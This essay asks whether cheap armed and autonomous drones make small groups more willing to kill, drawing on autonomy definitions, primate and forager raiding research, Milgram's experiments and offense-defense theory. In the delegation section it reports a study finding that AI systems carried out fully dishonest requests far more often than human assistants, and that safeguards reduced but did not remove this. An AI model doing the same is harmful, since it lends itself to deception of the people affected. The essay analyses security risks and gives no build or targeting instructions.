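# Do cheap autonomous weapons make small groups more likely to use violence?

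## What is the claim, and what counts as a cheap autonomous weapon?

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon, whether a person or software steers it. Armed drones once belonged to well-funded states, but small ones are now cheap enough for a militia or a single person to buy, and software is taking over parts of the pilot's work. Some researchers and security analysts expect this to make small actors (armed groups, gangs, factions and individuals without the resources of a state) more willing to kill. Their reasoning starts with the attacker's safety. Someone who has to get close to a victim may die in the attempt, and fear of such losses prevents some attacks, but a drone removes most of that danger.

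The most developed academic version of the argument is about states. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that governments hesitate to start wars in which they expect many of their soldiers to die, and that replacing soldiers with machines weakens this restraint. A government would then face less anger at home over a war of aggression against a much weaker enemy. It would also be more willing to risk small clashes with an equal, any of which might grow. Each war may kill fewer people, but the total may still rise because there are more wars. The argument concedes a good deal to the weapons' defenders by assuming that the machines kill no more civilians than soldiers would, and it implies that better machines make the problem worse. However, this is a position paper and does not test whether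 governments behave this way.

Despite the title, the argument hardly depends on autonomy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the effect occurs whether people control the weapons strictly or barely at all, as long as machines replace people on the battlefield. They expect a nation without such weapons to respond with terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because it cannot inflict casualties on its attacker in battle.

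In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), Brian Fishman makes the strongest claim about small actors who have these weapons. "Advanced violence is democratizing," he writes, and he expects ever-smaller groups to use targeted violence more effectively and from further away. Fishman directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorist and hate groups. He discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety infrastructure to AI developers, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

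Fishman's best point concerns reliability. A weapon that picks its own targets is imprecise, wastes expensive equipment when it fails, and causes political and moral trouble when it kills the wrong people. These problems matter to an army but much less to a group that already attacks soft targets with crude munitions, so a weapon too unreliable for an army may still be useful to a terrorist. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality of military training data to be the main limit on how well such weapons work and how far they spread, but Fishman's point makes this less reassuring, because poor data would deter only buyers who care about accuracy. Fishman also thinks AI will make targeted violence at a distance easier for people with little training or commitment, much as it has helped such people build software. He forecasts such attacks within a few years, based on analogy and professional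 judgment rather than a count of attacks.

### Four predictions

The argument bundles together four predictions, and each could come true without the others:

- Small groups gain power: the same people and money achieve more.
- Attacks become more frequent.
- Assassination, the killing of a chosen person for political ends, spreads.
- Deterrence weakens, so that the threat of punishment restrains fewer attackers.

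The first and last of these were already circulating several years ago. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, commenting on an *Atlantic* article by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, said that the biggest disruption from autonomous weapons would be the leverage they give small actors. It added that attacks would be hard to deter because the systems are so nimble.

It is tempting to treat more power as if it meant more attacks. But a group that can hit harder may get what it wants with fewer strikes, or with a threat. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, keep the two apart. They write the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

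expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They think the spread of fighting skills and technology from war zones probably raises the chance that an attack succeeds but is unlikely to increase attempts. AI help with planning, in their view, probably increases both attempts and the chance of success, because it makes more people able to try. These judgments, based on case studies and literature, cover the direction of change but not its size. They also concern catastrophic attacks, whereas most of what small actors do with drones is far smaller.

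Measures of frequency can also mislead because of substitution, which means using a new weapon for an attack that would have happened anyway. If a gang that used to shoot its rivals now bombs them from the air, drone attacks increase without any increase in violence. A count of drone attacks therefore cannot show whether the second prediction is true. The same error can affect tests of the third prediction, since a drone may replace a gunman.

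### Degrees of autonomy

At the lowest degree, remote piloting, a person steers the drone all the way to impact.

The middle degree is assisted final guidance, in which a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch. Breaking Defense (2025) put that stretch at 100 to 1,000 meters for drones in Ukraine. A remotely piloted drone can crash because its pilot is tired, frightened or badly trained, or because jamming cuts the control signal. Software that finishes the approach removes much of that risk. It was still scarce in 2024, when only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv put on contract definitely used AI guidance. The underlying research came from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms developing such software as a separate product that works across different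 aircraft, which means autonomy can be added to a drone after it is built.

An autonomous weapon is one with the highest degree of autonomy, meaning that once launched, it selects and strikes targets without further human action. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats selection as the "definitional core" because it separates these weapons from software that only advises a human and from weapons sent at a target a human has already chosen. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the UN talks on the subject, defines them in nearly the same way and includes weapons that a human supervises while they operate.

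The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the agreed characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between directing a system at a particular formation that military personnel have identified and giving it a class of targets from which it selects.

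Defining autonomous weapons by what they can do suits arms control. It suits the study of violence less well, because explaining an attack depends on what the weapon actually did. If a person flew a drone into a car, the drone was remotely piloted in that attack, even if it could have chosen its own target. It is also difficult to decide what counts as part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition must also cover the software that selects targets and directs force, because a definition based only on the munition misses where the lethal decision is made.

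Weapons that select their own targets remain uncommon. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists as saying that such weapons had appeared in conflict zones in a few cases but were not in wide use. The Cipher Brief also describes full autonomy as rare and finds that software mostly handles final guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) makes the most specific claim, that Ukrainian forces reportedly tested drones around mid-2024 that killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. Small Wars Journal calls this, if confirmed, the first publicly reported use of its kind. That is doubtful, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues had already cited reports of machines attacking without direct human involvement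 in Ukraine and elsewhere. They also note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat, so a firm count isn't possible. All these cases involve military forces, so they reveal little about what a small group would do.

### Cheapness, distance and autonomy

The term "cheap autonomous weapon" combines three changes in how an attack is carried out. The attack takes less money and material (cheapness), the attacker's people stay away from the victim (distance), and software does some or all of the steering and target selection (autonomy).

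A weapon can be cheap, autonomous or usable from a distance without being all three. The Reaper, a large American drone, keeps its crew far from the target but costs more than any gang could afford. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Valkyrie, an American combat drone, among the budget options, but at $2 million to $5 million apiece it is cheap only by an air force's standards. A suicide bombing is cheap but requires the attacker to be at the target. A small drone with a human pilot is cheap and works from a distance, but it isn't autonomous. Crude autonomy is also old, since naval mines and torpedoes can be considered very simple autonomous weapons, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note.

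Most of what is known about small groups' use of drones comes from drones that people pilot remotely. Researchers can use this evidence to test claims about low cost and distance, but they can only extrapolate from it to autonomy.

The three may converge, however. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomy will spread widely because the core software is open and the hardware is modest. In their example, an advanced autonomous aircraft carries a computer with less than one forty-eighth of the performance that would have triggered US export controls at the time. If they are right, an actor that can afford a drone will eventually be able to afford one that needs less human piloting.

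### A decision rule

The argument says that some attacks which were not worth their risks will become worth them. A simple rule makes that precise. An actor attacks when

pB − c − rL − qR > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is the benefit if it does, so pB is the expected gain. The material cost is c. The chance of losing the attackers is r, and L is the harm that loss would do to the actor. The chance of being identified and punished is q, and R is the harm the punishment would do to the actor. B, c, L and R all have to be in the same unit, which is unrealistic but useful.

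The threshold for violence is the point at which an actor expects to gain more from an attack than it expects to lose, that is, where the sum crosses zero. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success an actor will accept:

p = (c + rL + qR) / B

A smaller numerator lets an actor act on a lower chance of success. Reciprocal risk is the danger an attacker accepts, either during the attack (rL) or from later retaliation (qR). A weapon can remove the danger during the attack without changing the danger of retaliation.

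Each of the three changes could push on several terms, sometimes in opposite directions.

| Term | Cheapness | Distance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (success) | Up, if the actor can afford repeated tries; down, if cheap weapons fail more | Up against guarded targets; down where jamming cuts the link | Up where jamming or poor piloting causes failures; down where software picks the wrong target |
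| c (material cost) | Down | Either way, depending on the weapon it replaces | Up at first; down as software spreads and trained pilots matter less |
| r (loss of attackers) | Little direct effect | Down, often close to zero during the strike | Slightly down, since a remote pilot is already far away |
| q (identification and punishment) | Down, if the parts are on sale everywhere | Down, with nobody at the scene to catch; up, if wreckage or recordings lead back | Uncertain |

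How much this matters depends on the quantities the weapon doesn't change. If distance cuts the chance of loss from r to r′, the attack gains (r − r′)L in value. For a small faction whose few trained members are hard to replace, L is large and so is the gain. Fishman observes that terrorists have long made up for poor technology by building cultures of self-sacrifice. For a group with volunteers willing to die, L may be close to zero, in which case a lower chance of loss adds almost no value. Likewise, a gang facing a capable police force may care mainly about qR. Here q depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it, and on whether anyone can reach the culprit afterwards.

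An actor with a budget M can pay for at most M/c attacks, so a fall in c also permits more attacks even if every one already satisfied the inequality. A new weapon may replace an older one in an attack that would have happened anyway. It adds an attack only where the sum was negative with every older weapon and is positive with the new one.

The rule also seems to conflict with Kempkey and colleagues' judgment that transferred skills will raise success without raising attempts. If p rises, pB rises, and some attacks that were not worthwhile should become so. Both can hold if few actors are near the threshold, because most have no wish to attack and the rest would attack anyway. Only evidence can show how many actors are near the threshold for a given kind of violence.

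### What the rule leaves out

Angry people attack even when they expect to lose more than they gain. If anger drives most killings, weapons that are cheaper and safer to use will change how people kill more than whether they do. Honor can make such weapons less appealing. A fighter who earns status by facing danger gains less from a strike made at a safe distance, and a movement that celebrates its martyrs has no martyr to celebrate when it sends a machine.

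The assumption that an actor is a single mind fails because groups have internal politics. A leader seldom bears r himself when he orders a raid (a surprise attack by a party that expects to kill and withdraw with little loss), and he may have given little weight to his followers' lives all along. A drone therefore changes less for him than for his followers, who no longer have to agree to go. A faction may also strike to compete with a rival for recruits, or to wreck a peace its own leaders want, in which case B has little to do with the victim.

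Killing more people does not necessarily increase the benefit, either. Fishman notes that many terrorist groups try to calibrate their violence carefully. If such a group expects to lose supporters when it kills the wrong people, an autonomous weapon that might do so lowers B or raises R, which could make the group more cautious. Finally, p, q and r are the actor's guesses. A group that wrongly believes nobody can trace its drone will act as if q were zero.

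## Do people attack more readily when attacking is safe?

Keeping a weapon's user out of danger can make violence more likely only if danger was deterring someone. Most of the research on whether danger deters attackers concerns raids among chimpanzees and among people in small societies without governments. None of these raids involved cheap or autonomous weapons, but they are relevant to weapons used from a distance, because a raider who surprises a sleeping camp and a pilot who sits miles from the target both have little to fear during the attack.

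The imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which the primatologist Richard Wrangham set out in 1999, holds that groups kill members of rival groups mainly when they can do so at little risk to themselves. Such opportunities are common when groups defend territories, so that weakening a neighbor brings more land and food, and when they split into parties of changing size, so that a large party sometimes meets a lone rival. Wrangham argues that animals that took these opportunities left more surviving offspring, so natural selection favored a readiness to look for them.

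### Chimpanzees

When two chimpanzee parties with several males each meet, they rarely fight. They scream, charge and retreat, sometimes for 45 minutes or more, and hardly touch each other. Killings happen when several males find a single male or a mother with her infant. Field researchers have compiled 152 killings from 15 communities, although they saw only 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. About two-thirds involved attacks on another community, and the attackers outnumbered their victims by a median of eight to one. Victims had broken bones and torn chests, and attackers castrated some of them, but no killer suffered more than scratches. In nine closely studied communities, the median death rate from such attacks was 69 to 287 per 100,000 a year, and about half of the dead were infants.

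The eight-to-one figure probably overstates how choosy chimpanzees are, because it comes from attacks that ended in a death. A lone victim is easier to kill than a party of five, so the ratio would be high even if chimpanzees attacked whomever they met. Experiments avoid this problem by testing what chimpanzees do before a fight. In those that *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reviews, researchers played a strange male's call through a loudspeaker, and only parties with at least three adult males approached. Together with mathematical models, the experiments suggest that chimpanzees contest an encounter when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to one. This ratio may be so much lower because approaching a call commits an animal to much less than a killing does. The primatologist Christophe Boesch and his colleagues have suggested that chimpanzees may also attack without a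 large advantage, but they described no such case.

Mountain gorillas provide something closer to a before-and-after comparison. Clashes between their groups usually involve a few adult males and end in minor injuries. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* describes attacks by whole coalitions, which observers first saw after many groups had come to contain several adult males. In earlier groups, an attacker would have had few strong allies and run a much greater risk. The timing fits the hypothesis well. However, the observers saw few attacks and did not know what set them off, so the change in group structure may have mattered for some other reason.

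There is also evidence that killing benefits the attackers. After the chimpanzees of Ngogo in Uganda had killed many of their neighbors and taken over territory, their females bore more young and more of the infants survived, according to *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*.

Researchers disagree about how far the chimpanzee evidence applies to people. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they are not known to raid. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, notes that western chimpanzees also kill less often than eastern ones. He concludes that neither chimpanzees nor bonobos are a reliable guide to the ancestor they shared with humans six to nine million years ago. He finds the comparison more useful for working out the conditions in which killing benefits the attackers. On that reading,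 chimpanzees show that an animal can weigh its own risk before attacking, but evidence about people is needed to show whether they do the same.

### Raiders and their losses

Raiding was the most common kind of fighting in small societies without chiefs or armies. *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare* (Glowacki and Wrangham, 2013) suggests that raiders often passed up plunder and captives because taking them would have slowed their retreat. The Mundurucu of Brazil, for example, hurried home after a successful raid before the enemy could gather reinforcements. In terms of the decision rule, these raiders accepted a smaller benefit (B) for a smaller chance of loss (r).

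Some raiders reduced their own risk to almost nothing. The Waorani of Ecuador had the highest rate of violent death on record for any human population. In a tally of 551 people over five generations, violence accounted for 54 percent of male deaths and 39 percent of female deaths. Yet when the anthropologist Stephen Beckerman and his colleagues collected the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors and the recollections of 121 elders, they found no report of a raider who died or was seriously injured during a raid.

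The attacks themselves were nearly free of risk, but raiders could still be killed in retaliation. *When cooperation begets cooperation* recounts that two men joined or provoked the vast majority of these Waorani raids, and that avengers eventually killed both of them. The prospect of retaliation evidently didn't stop them from raiding. If r is already close to zero, as in these raids, a drone can't lower it much further. A drone would make more difference against victims who are awake, armed or guarded, whom a raiding party would have left alone.

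Napoleon Chagnon, who studied the Yanomamo of the Amazon, estimated in an interview that 5 percent or fewer of them were killed or injured while raiding, and that most of these were injured rather than killed. It isn't clear whether the figure refers to a single raid or to a man's whole life. If it's 5 percent per raid, a man who goes on ten raids has about a 40 percent chance of being killed or injured.

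In western Alaska, by contrast, attacking was dangerous. Of 58 fights between societies there that the anthropologist Ernest Burch reconstructed, the attackers won 40 and lost 16, more than a quarter, and the winners usually massacred the losers. A raid depends on surprise, and victims who detect the raiders first can ambush them. Raiders therefore faced either an easy killing or a disaster, and may have set out because they expected the easy killing. If they attack with a weapon that strikes from a distance, they lose only the weapon when the surprise fails.

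All these figures depend on memory, which could bias them in either direction. A man who died on his first raid could not tell an anthropologist about it, and a community may prefer to forget its defeats. Both would make raiding look safer than it was. The Waorani elders' recollections are somewhat less prone to this bias, since an elder could remember a relative who never came back. But people also love to tell of a successful defense, which would exaggerate the attackers' losses. Burch's numbers could have both biases.

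Raiders' behavior before a fight is in some ways better evidence than the number who died. Nobody could compel a man to join a raid, and men often dropped out before it took place. Yanomamo parties sometimes lost their nerve on the way and turned back. These men wanted to attack but judged it too dangerous, so a safer weapon might have led them to go ahead. However, nobody has counted the abandoned raids, so the number of attacks that danger prevented is unknown.

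### A model of raiding

A formal model of raiding treats each side as a coalition of males who differ in fighting strength. It extends earlier work on how male primates join forces within a group. Successful raids depend mainly on how often a very strong party meets a very weak one. That in turn depends on how much party sizes vary and how unevenly strength is spread among the males. In a simplified version, a party can raid safely when

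S_A ≥ k × S_D

where S_A is the strength of the attackers, S_D is the strength of the defenders, and k is the margin that makes the attack safe.

An invented example shows why variation in party size matters. Suppose all males are equally strong and attackers need at least three times the defenders' numbers (k = 3). If parties on both sides range from one to nine males, with every size equally likely, the party that moves first is large enough to attack safely in 12 of 81 possible encounters, or about 15 percent. If parties range only from four to six, the average size is the same but a safe attack is never possible. The hypothesis uses this difference to explain why lethal raiding appears in species that split into parties of changing size. The formal model also gives a possible explanation for why bonobos don't raid, which is that females may join the defense and make the defending side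 larger.

Chimpanzees gain an advantage through superior numbers, but people can also gain one through weapons and surprise. In the model, part of human raiding results from the gap in fighting ability between armed raiders and victims caught unarmed. If surprise makes one raider worth three victims, and each side has four to six members, the attackers have a sufficient advantage in six of the nine possible combinations of party sizes.

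This reasoning assumes that a safe attack is also likely to succeed, but a drone attack need not be. When eight chimpanzees catch one rival, their numbers make the attack both safe and almost certain to succeed. A drone's user is safe because they stay out of reach, even if the weapon misses or the defenders shoot it down. Weak actors can therefore attack strong ones safely, which a raiding party could do only by surprise. The model doesn't cover whether weak actors would find such attacks worthwhile if many failed.

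Safety alone isn't enough to make people join a fight. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik, 2017) describes larger wars in which each man joins only if he expects a net gain and the attackers can overpower the defenders. In this model, other things being equal, egalitarian groups tend to defeat more despotic ones, even when the despotic side is stronger, probably because more men in an egalitarian group stand to gain from victory.

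The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides question whether attackers need to be safe at all. According to The Living Fossils' *War. What is it good for?*, they argued that natural selection could favor starting an attack even when the chance of death is high, provided, roughly, that the attackers are confident of winning, nobody knows in advance who will die, and the survivors share gains large enough to make up for the losses on average. Tooby and Cosmides offered no mathematical model. If they are right, people can evolve to accept danger as long as they share it fairly, and removing the danger would change their behavior less than the imbalance-of-power hypothesis implies.

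### Aversion, peace and reward

The anthropologist Paul Roscoe disputes the idea that people have an evolved readiness to kill. In *Intelligence, Coalitional Killing, and the Antecedents of War* (2007), he argues that humans, like many other animals, have a strong aversion to killing their own kind. He says they kill anyway because they are intelligent enough to foresee what they would gain by killing and to find ways to suppress the aversion.

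Roscoe and Wrangham agree that people kill when they see an advantage in it. They disagree about what an attacker has to overcome. If Roscoe is right, the decision rule needs another cost, a, for the killer's own reluctance:

pB − c − rL − qR − a > 0

A safer weapon reduces rL but may not change a. We can't tell from the raiding evidence whether distance also reduces a, because most raiders killed at close range.

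Researchers who favor the imbalance-of-power hypothesis have looked for reluctance in accounts of hunter-gatherer raids and found none. They think reluctance makes more sense in armies, which force men to fight. But even soldiers are not always reluctant. The historian Joanna Bourke reports that in the Second World War, Allied troops sometimes would not stop killing Japanese prisoners until they were promised ice cream or extra leave. Still, an ethnographer who recorded tactics and casualties could easily have missed what the raiders felt, so the lack of reluctance in these accounts is weak evidence against Roscoe.

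Researchers also disagree about foragers who seem to have had no war. In *Science*, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) searched the ethnographies of 21 mobile foraging societies and found 148 killings, about a third of which they classed as between groups. They concluded that such societies are not particularly warlike. Glowacki, who has worked with Wrangham on raiding, objects that they recorded no war deaths for any society whose ethnographer described war but gave no number of dead. The Yukaghir of Siberia therefore appear in their data as having no war, although the same source describes raids, watchmen and a constant readiness to kill certain neighbors. Raymond Hames later reanalyzed the data without the unclear cases and found that about half of the killings were between groups.

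Glowacki accepts that some foragers lived without war, including the Semai of Malaysia. He argues that fear of more powerful neighbors was an important reason, so such groups are poor evidence about a world in which all neighbors were foragers. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts peace in these cases, because the Semai could not have attacked anyone safely. But no observation could refute the hypothesis if we infer whether a group had an advantage from whether it raided. To test it properly, researchers need to measure each side's strength before looking at who attacked whom.

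The argument about peaceful foragers matters more for the history of war than for the question about weapons, because people respond to danger in much the same way whether they inherited their caution or learned it from their elders. Glowacki concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups both predate farming, and that our ancestors moved between them according to circumstances.

Culture can also encourage people to take risks in war. There is no evidence that chimpanzees reward males who join an attack or punish those who stay away, whereas human societies often honor their warriors. Glowacki and Wrangham studied 20 small societies with estimates of war deaths and counted the kinds of benefit a warrior could receive in each, such as captives, livestock, a title or a better marriage. The count ranged from zero among the Semai to eight among the Kalinga of the Philippines. The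 most common benefit was prestige, which ethnographers mentioned in 14 societies. Societies that offered more kinds of benefit tended to have higher death rates from war, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was about the same for the ten foraging societies alone but close to zero for the ten farming societies.

This is weaker support for their hypothesis than it looks. Constant war could lead a society to honor its warriors, instead of the other way around. Glowacki and Wrangham note that the number of kinds of reward is a poor measure of how much those rewards were worth. A society's death rate from war also includes people whom enemies killed at home, so the rate could be high because neighbors raided often, even if the society's own warriors took few risks.

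Some men accept danger for the sake of reward. Among the Cheyenne of the North American plains, war chiefs died at a higher rate than peace chiefs, and men from poor families seem to have become war chiefs to improve their chances of having children. A weapon that is safer for its user would probably matter more to men with families, property or standing to protect.

### Attack and defense in two experiments

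Unlike ethnographers, experimenters can vary the circumstances of an attack while keeping everything else the same. Lopez (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of War*, asked 195 American students to imagine themselves as poor, horse-riding nomads in the year 1050. In one story, the group was deciding whether to fight off raiders from a neighboring Chinese province who had killed and kidnapped some of its people. In the other, the group was deciding whether to seize a rich city whose men were "short, weak, and cowardly." Every student read both stories and rated how willing they would be to take part, from one to seven.

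The students were much more willing to defend than to attack. In Lopez's statistical model, willingness to defend averaged about 6.2 among men and 5.6 among women, compared with 4.4 and 3.6 for willingness to attack. Expected personal gain predicted willingness to attack more strongly than willingness to defend. Expected gain to the group seemed to matter more in defense, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who were willing to fight also wanted to punish those who stayed behind, but this link was weaker in the attack story. Lopez's explanation is that a successful defense makes everyone in the group safer, whether they fought or not, while the spoils of an attack go mostly to the people who took part.

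The second experiment, with 188 students, comes closer to testing the imbalance-of-power hypothesis because it varied the strength of the attacking side. Half the students read that enough people had volunteered for success to be likely, and half read that the party would probably fail unless more joined. Men were nearly a point more willing to attack when the party was short of people, the opposite of what a simple preference for attacking from strength would predict. Lopez had expected this result, reasoning that once a party is large enough to win, each extra man only reduces everyone's share of the loot. The overall pattern, in which men and women reacted differently to numbers in attack and defense, fell just short of statistical significance.

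Neither experiment tested danger directly. In the second, students read that a party too small to take the city would go home empty-handed, so failure meant losing the loot but not their lives. The attack story had also described the enemy as weak, yet students were still far less willing to attack than to defend. This suggests that a favorable balance of power doesn't make people want to attack when they see no reason to. Lopez acknowledges that students imagining a distant past are a narrow basis for general claims, and his results don't show that people evolved special instincts for war.

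Lopez's results may matter most for how leaders present an attack. He thinks an earlier study found no difference between attack and defense because its attack story, about a war over oil prices, read like retaliation for an injury. If he is right, a faction that describes its strikes as a response to aggression can draw on people's greater willingness to fight in defense. A safe weapon would then make the most difference to groups that already see themselves as under attack.

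### Distance from the victim

Danger to oneself and reluctance to harm someone else are separate obstacles to violence, and a remotely piloted drone could weaken both. The sociologist Randall Collins describes a third. In *Violence: A Micro-sociological Theory* (2008), based on photographs, videos and accounts of real fights, he argues that facing an opponent creates a tension that makes most people incompetent at violence. They bluster, back away, or miss at close range. He argues that violence happens when someone gets around this tension, for example by attacking a victim who is already helpless, drawing on the support of a crowd, or striking from far enough away to avoid a confrontation.

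Collins's account applies fairly directly to remotely piloted drones, because a victim can't stare back at a pilot. It also suggests that if only a few people in any group are good at face-to-face violence, more people could become attackers with a weapon that avoids confrontation. There is some evidence that violence is concentrated in this way. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that among 137 Yanomamo men who had taken part in a killing, 60 percent had done so only once, while one man had taken part in 16. But Collins draws his evidence largely from brawls, riots, policing and battle, where confrontation is hard to avoid. A small group that plants a bomb or shoots someone from behind already avoids confrontation, so a drone would give the group less of a psychological advantage.

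Claims that soldiers are reluctant to kill often go back to S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that no more than 15 to 25 percent of American riflemen fired their weapons in a typical engagement of the Second World War. He blamed this partly on a deep unwillingness to kill, and wrote that men who operated a heavy weapon as a team fired much more reliably.

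Historians have good reasons to doubt the figure. Roger Spiller found in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notes contain no calculation of it, and that a colleague who had accompanied him to interviews couldn't remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Robert Engen later examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed during the war and found no sign of widespread failure to fire. Even if Marshall's numbers were right, they would be weak evidence about drones. A rifleman may hold his fire because he sees no target or because shooting gives away his position. Attacking from a distance would remove his fear of return fire, whatever he felt about killing.

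The participants in Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s were in no danger, so fear for their own safety could not explain differences in how willing they were to hurt someone. An experimenter told each participant to give another man a stronger electric shock each time the man made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Milgram changed the distance between participant and victim, and in later versions he changed who gave the orders, who pressed the switch and who chose the strength of the shock.

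| Arrangement | Participants who went to the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room, pounding on the wall but otherwise silent | 65% |
| Victim in another room, with his protests audible | 62.5% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Participant has to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives the orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant does a supporting task | 92.5% |
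| Participant is free to choose the strength of the shock | 2.5% |

Participants in Milgram's experiments were less than half as likely to obey when they had to touch the victim as when he was farthest away. This is the clearest experimental sign that distance makes it easier to hurt someone. But it is also easier to doubt that a hidden victim is in real pain. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed participants' statements and found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. Disbelief may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of distance.

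In the table's last row, which matters most for small groups, the victim was also out of sight but nobody gave orders, and only one participant in 40 chose the maximum shock. Distance made people more willing to hurt someone when ordered to, but gave them little desire to do it on their own initiative. Milgram's results therefore apply better to a faction whose leader orders a strike than to an individual acting alone. His participants were also strangers with no grievance against the victim, which is rarely true of people who join an armed group.

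Research on American drone crews shows that distance doesn't remove the burden of killing. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman, Reardon and colleagues, 2014) found that 4.3 percent of the 1,084 operators surveyed reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 percent of military personnel returning from deployment. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed Air Force aircraft. The drone pilots initially appeared to have more mental health diagnoses, but the two groups had similar rates once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and previous deployments.

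One explanation is that these crews see their targets closely despite the distance. They may watch a person for hours before a strike and then see the bodies. Pilots of small drones also often watch the target through a camera until impact. An autonomous weapon could remove this visual contact, because nobody has to watch. But trauma is a poor measure of reluctance to kill, because someone can suffer afterwards without having hesitated at the time. The crews are also professionals who agreed to do the job, and shift work and long hours contribute to their distress.

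### Delegation

Autonomous weapons let attackers leave part of the decision to a machine, which distance alone doesn't. Milgram's experiments hint that sharing responsibility in this way could make people more willing to cause harm. When another person pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. They had helped, but could tell themselves that someone else had hurt the victim.

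Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the number themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, about three-quarters were honest when they had to give it explicit rules, but more than 80 percent cheated to some extent when they could only set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

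The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more here than the machine itself. Someone who sets a dial toward profit never has to tell the machine to lie, and may find it easier to feel honest. Sending a drone at a named person is similarly explicit, while giving an autonomous weapon a type of target to attack within an area is vaguer. If the effect carries over, people would find the vaguer order easier to give, and the weapons that leave the most choice to the machine would most weaken people's reluctance to attack.

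The comparison between the die task and killing needs to be made carefully, because nobody in the task got hurt, the sums were small, and most people already think of a small lie as a minor fault. Someone who cheats for a little money with a machine's help may still refuse to let a machine kill. People who order a killing also usually want a particular result and check whether it happened, which leaves less room for self-deception. The experiments support the general claim that vague delegation makes it easier for people to do things they disapprove of, but they can't show how large the effect would be when the act is lethal.

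Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were far more likely than human assistants to carry out a fully dishonest request, although participants did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. Safeguards reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. For violence, such compliance may matter more than the self-deception of the person giving the order. Glowacki and Wrangham note that among the Modoc of California, a man was almost completely free to refuse a call to join a war party, and most men ordinarily did. A leader who wanted a raid therefore had to find enough people who wanted it too. An autonomous weapon could require even fewer willing people than a remotely piloted one, although someone would still have to obtain, maintain and launch it.

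## Do weapons that kill at a distance favor the attacker?

A weapon that keeps its user out of reach can protect a defender as well as an attacker. The attacker gains less if the intended victims can also kill from a distance or shoot down incoming weapons. Political scientists study this as the offense-defense balance, which is how hard or costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

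### Offense-defense theory

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form in 1978. He wrote about states, which have no higher authority to protect them from each other. In his terms, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He divided this into two questions. The first is whether a defender has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar an attacker spends. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked.

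When striking first gives an advantage, even a state that wants nothing from its neighbor may be tempted to attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits. The neighbor can reason the same way. Jervis also expected wars under these conditions to be short and to benefit the winner, so leaders would arm early and read ambiguous signs as threats. When defense has the advantage, a frightened state can fortify its border without endangering anyone.

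The same logic could apply to two gangs that no police force restrains. If each can kill the other's leaders from the air and neither can protect its own, both have a reason to go first. The decision rule misses this, because it compares an attack with doing nothing and treats doing nothing as free. If W is the harm a group expects to suffer by waiting, it attacks when

pB − c − rL − qR > −W

A weapon that is hard to stop therefore raises p for its owner and W for everyone within the owner's reach.

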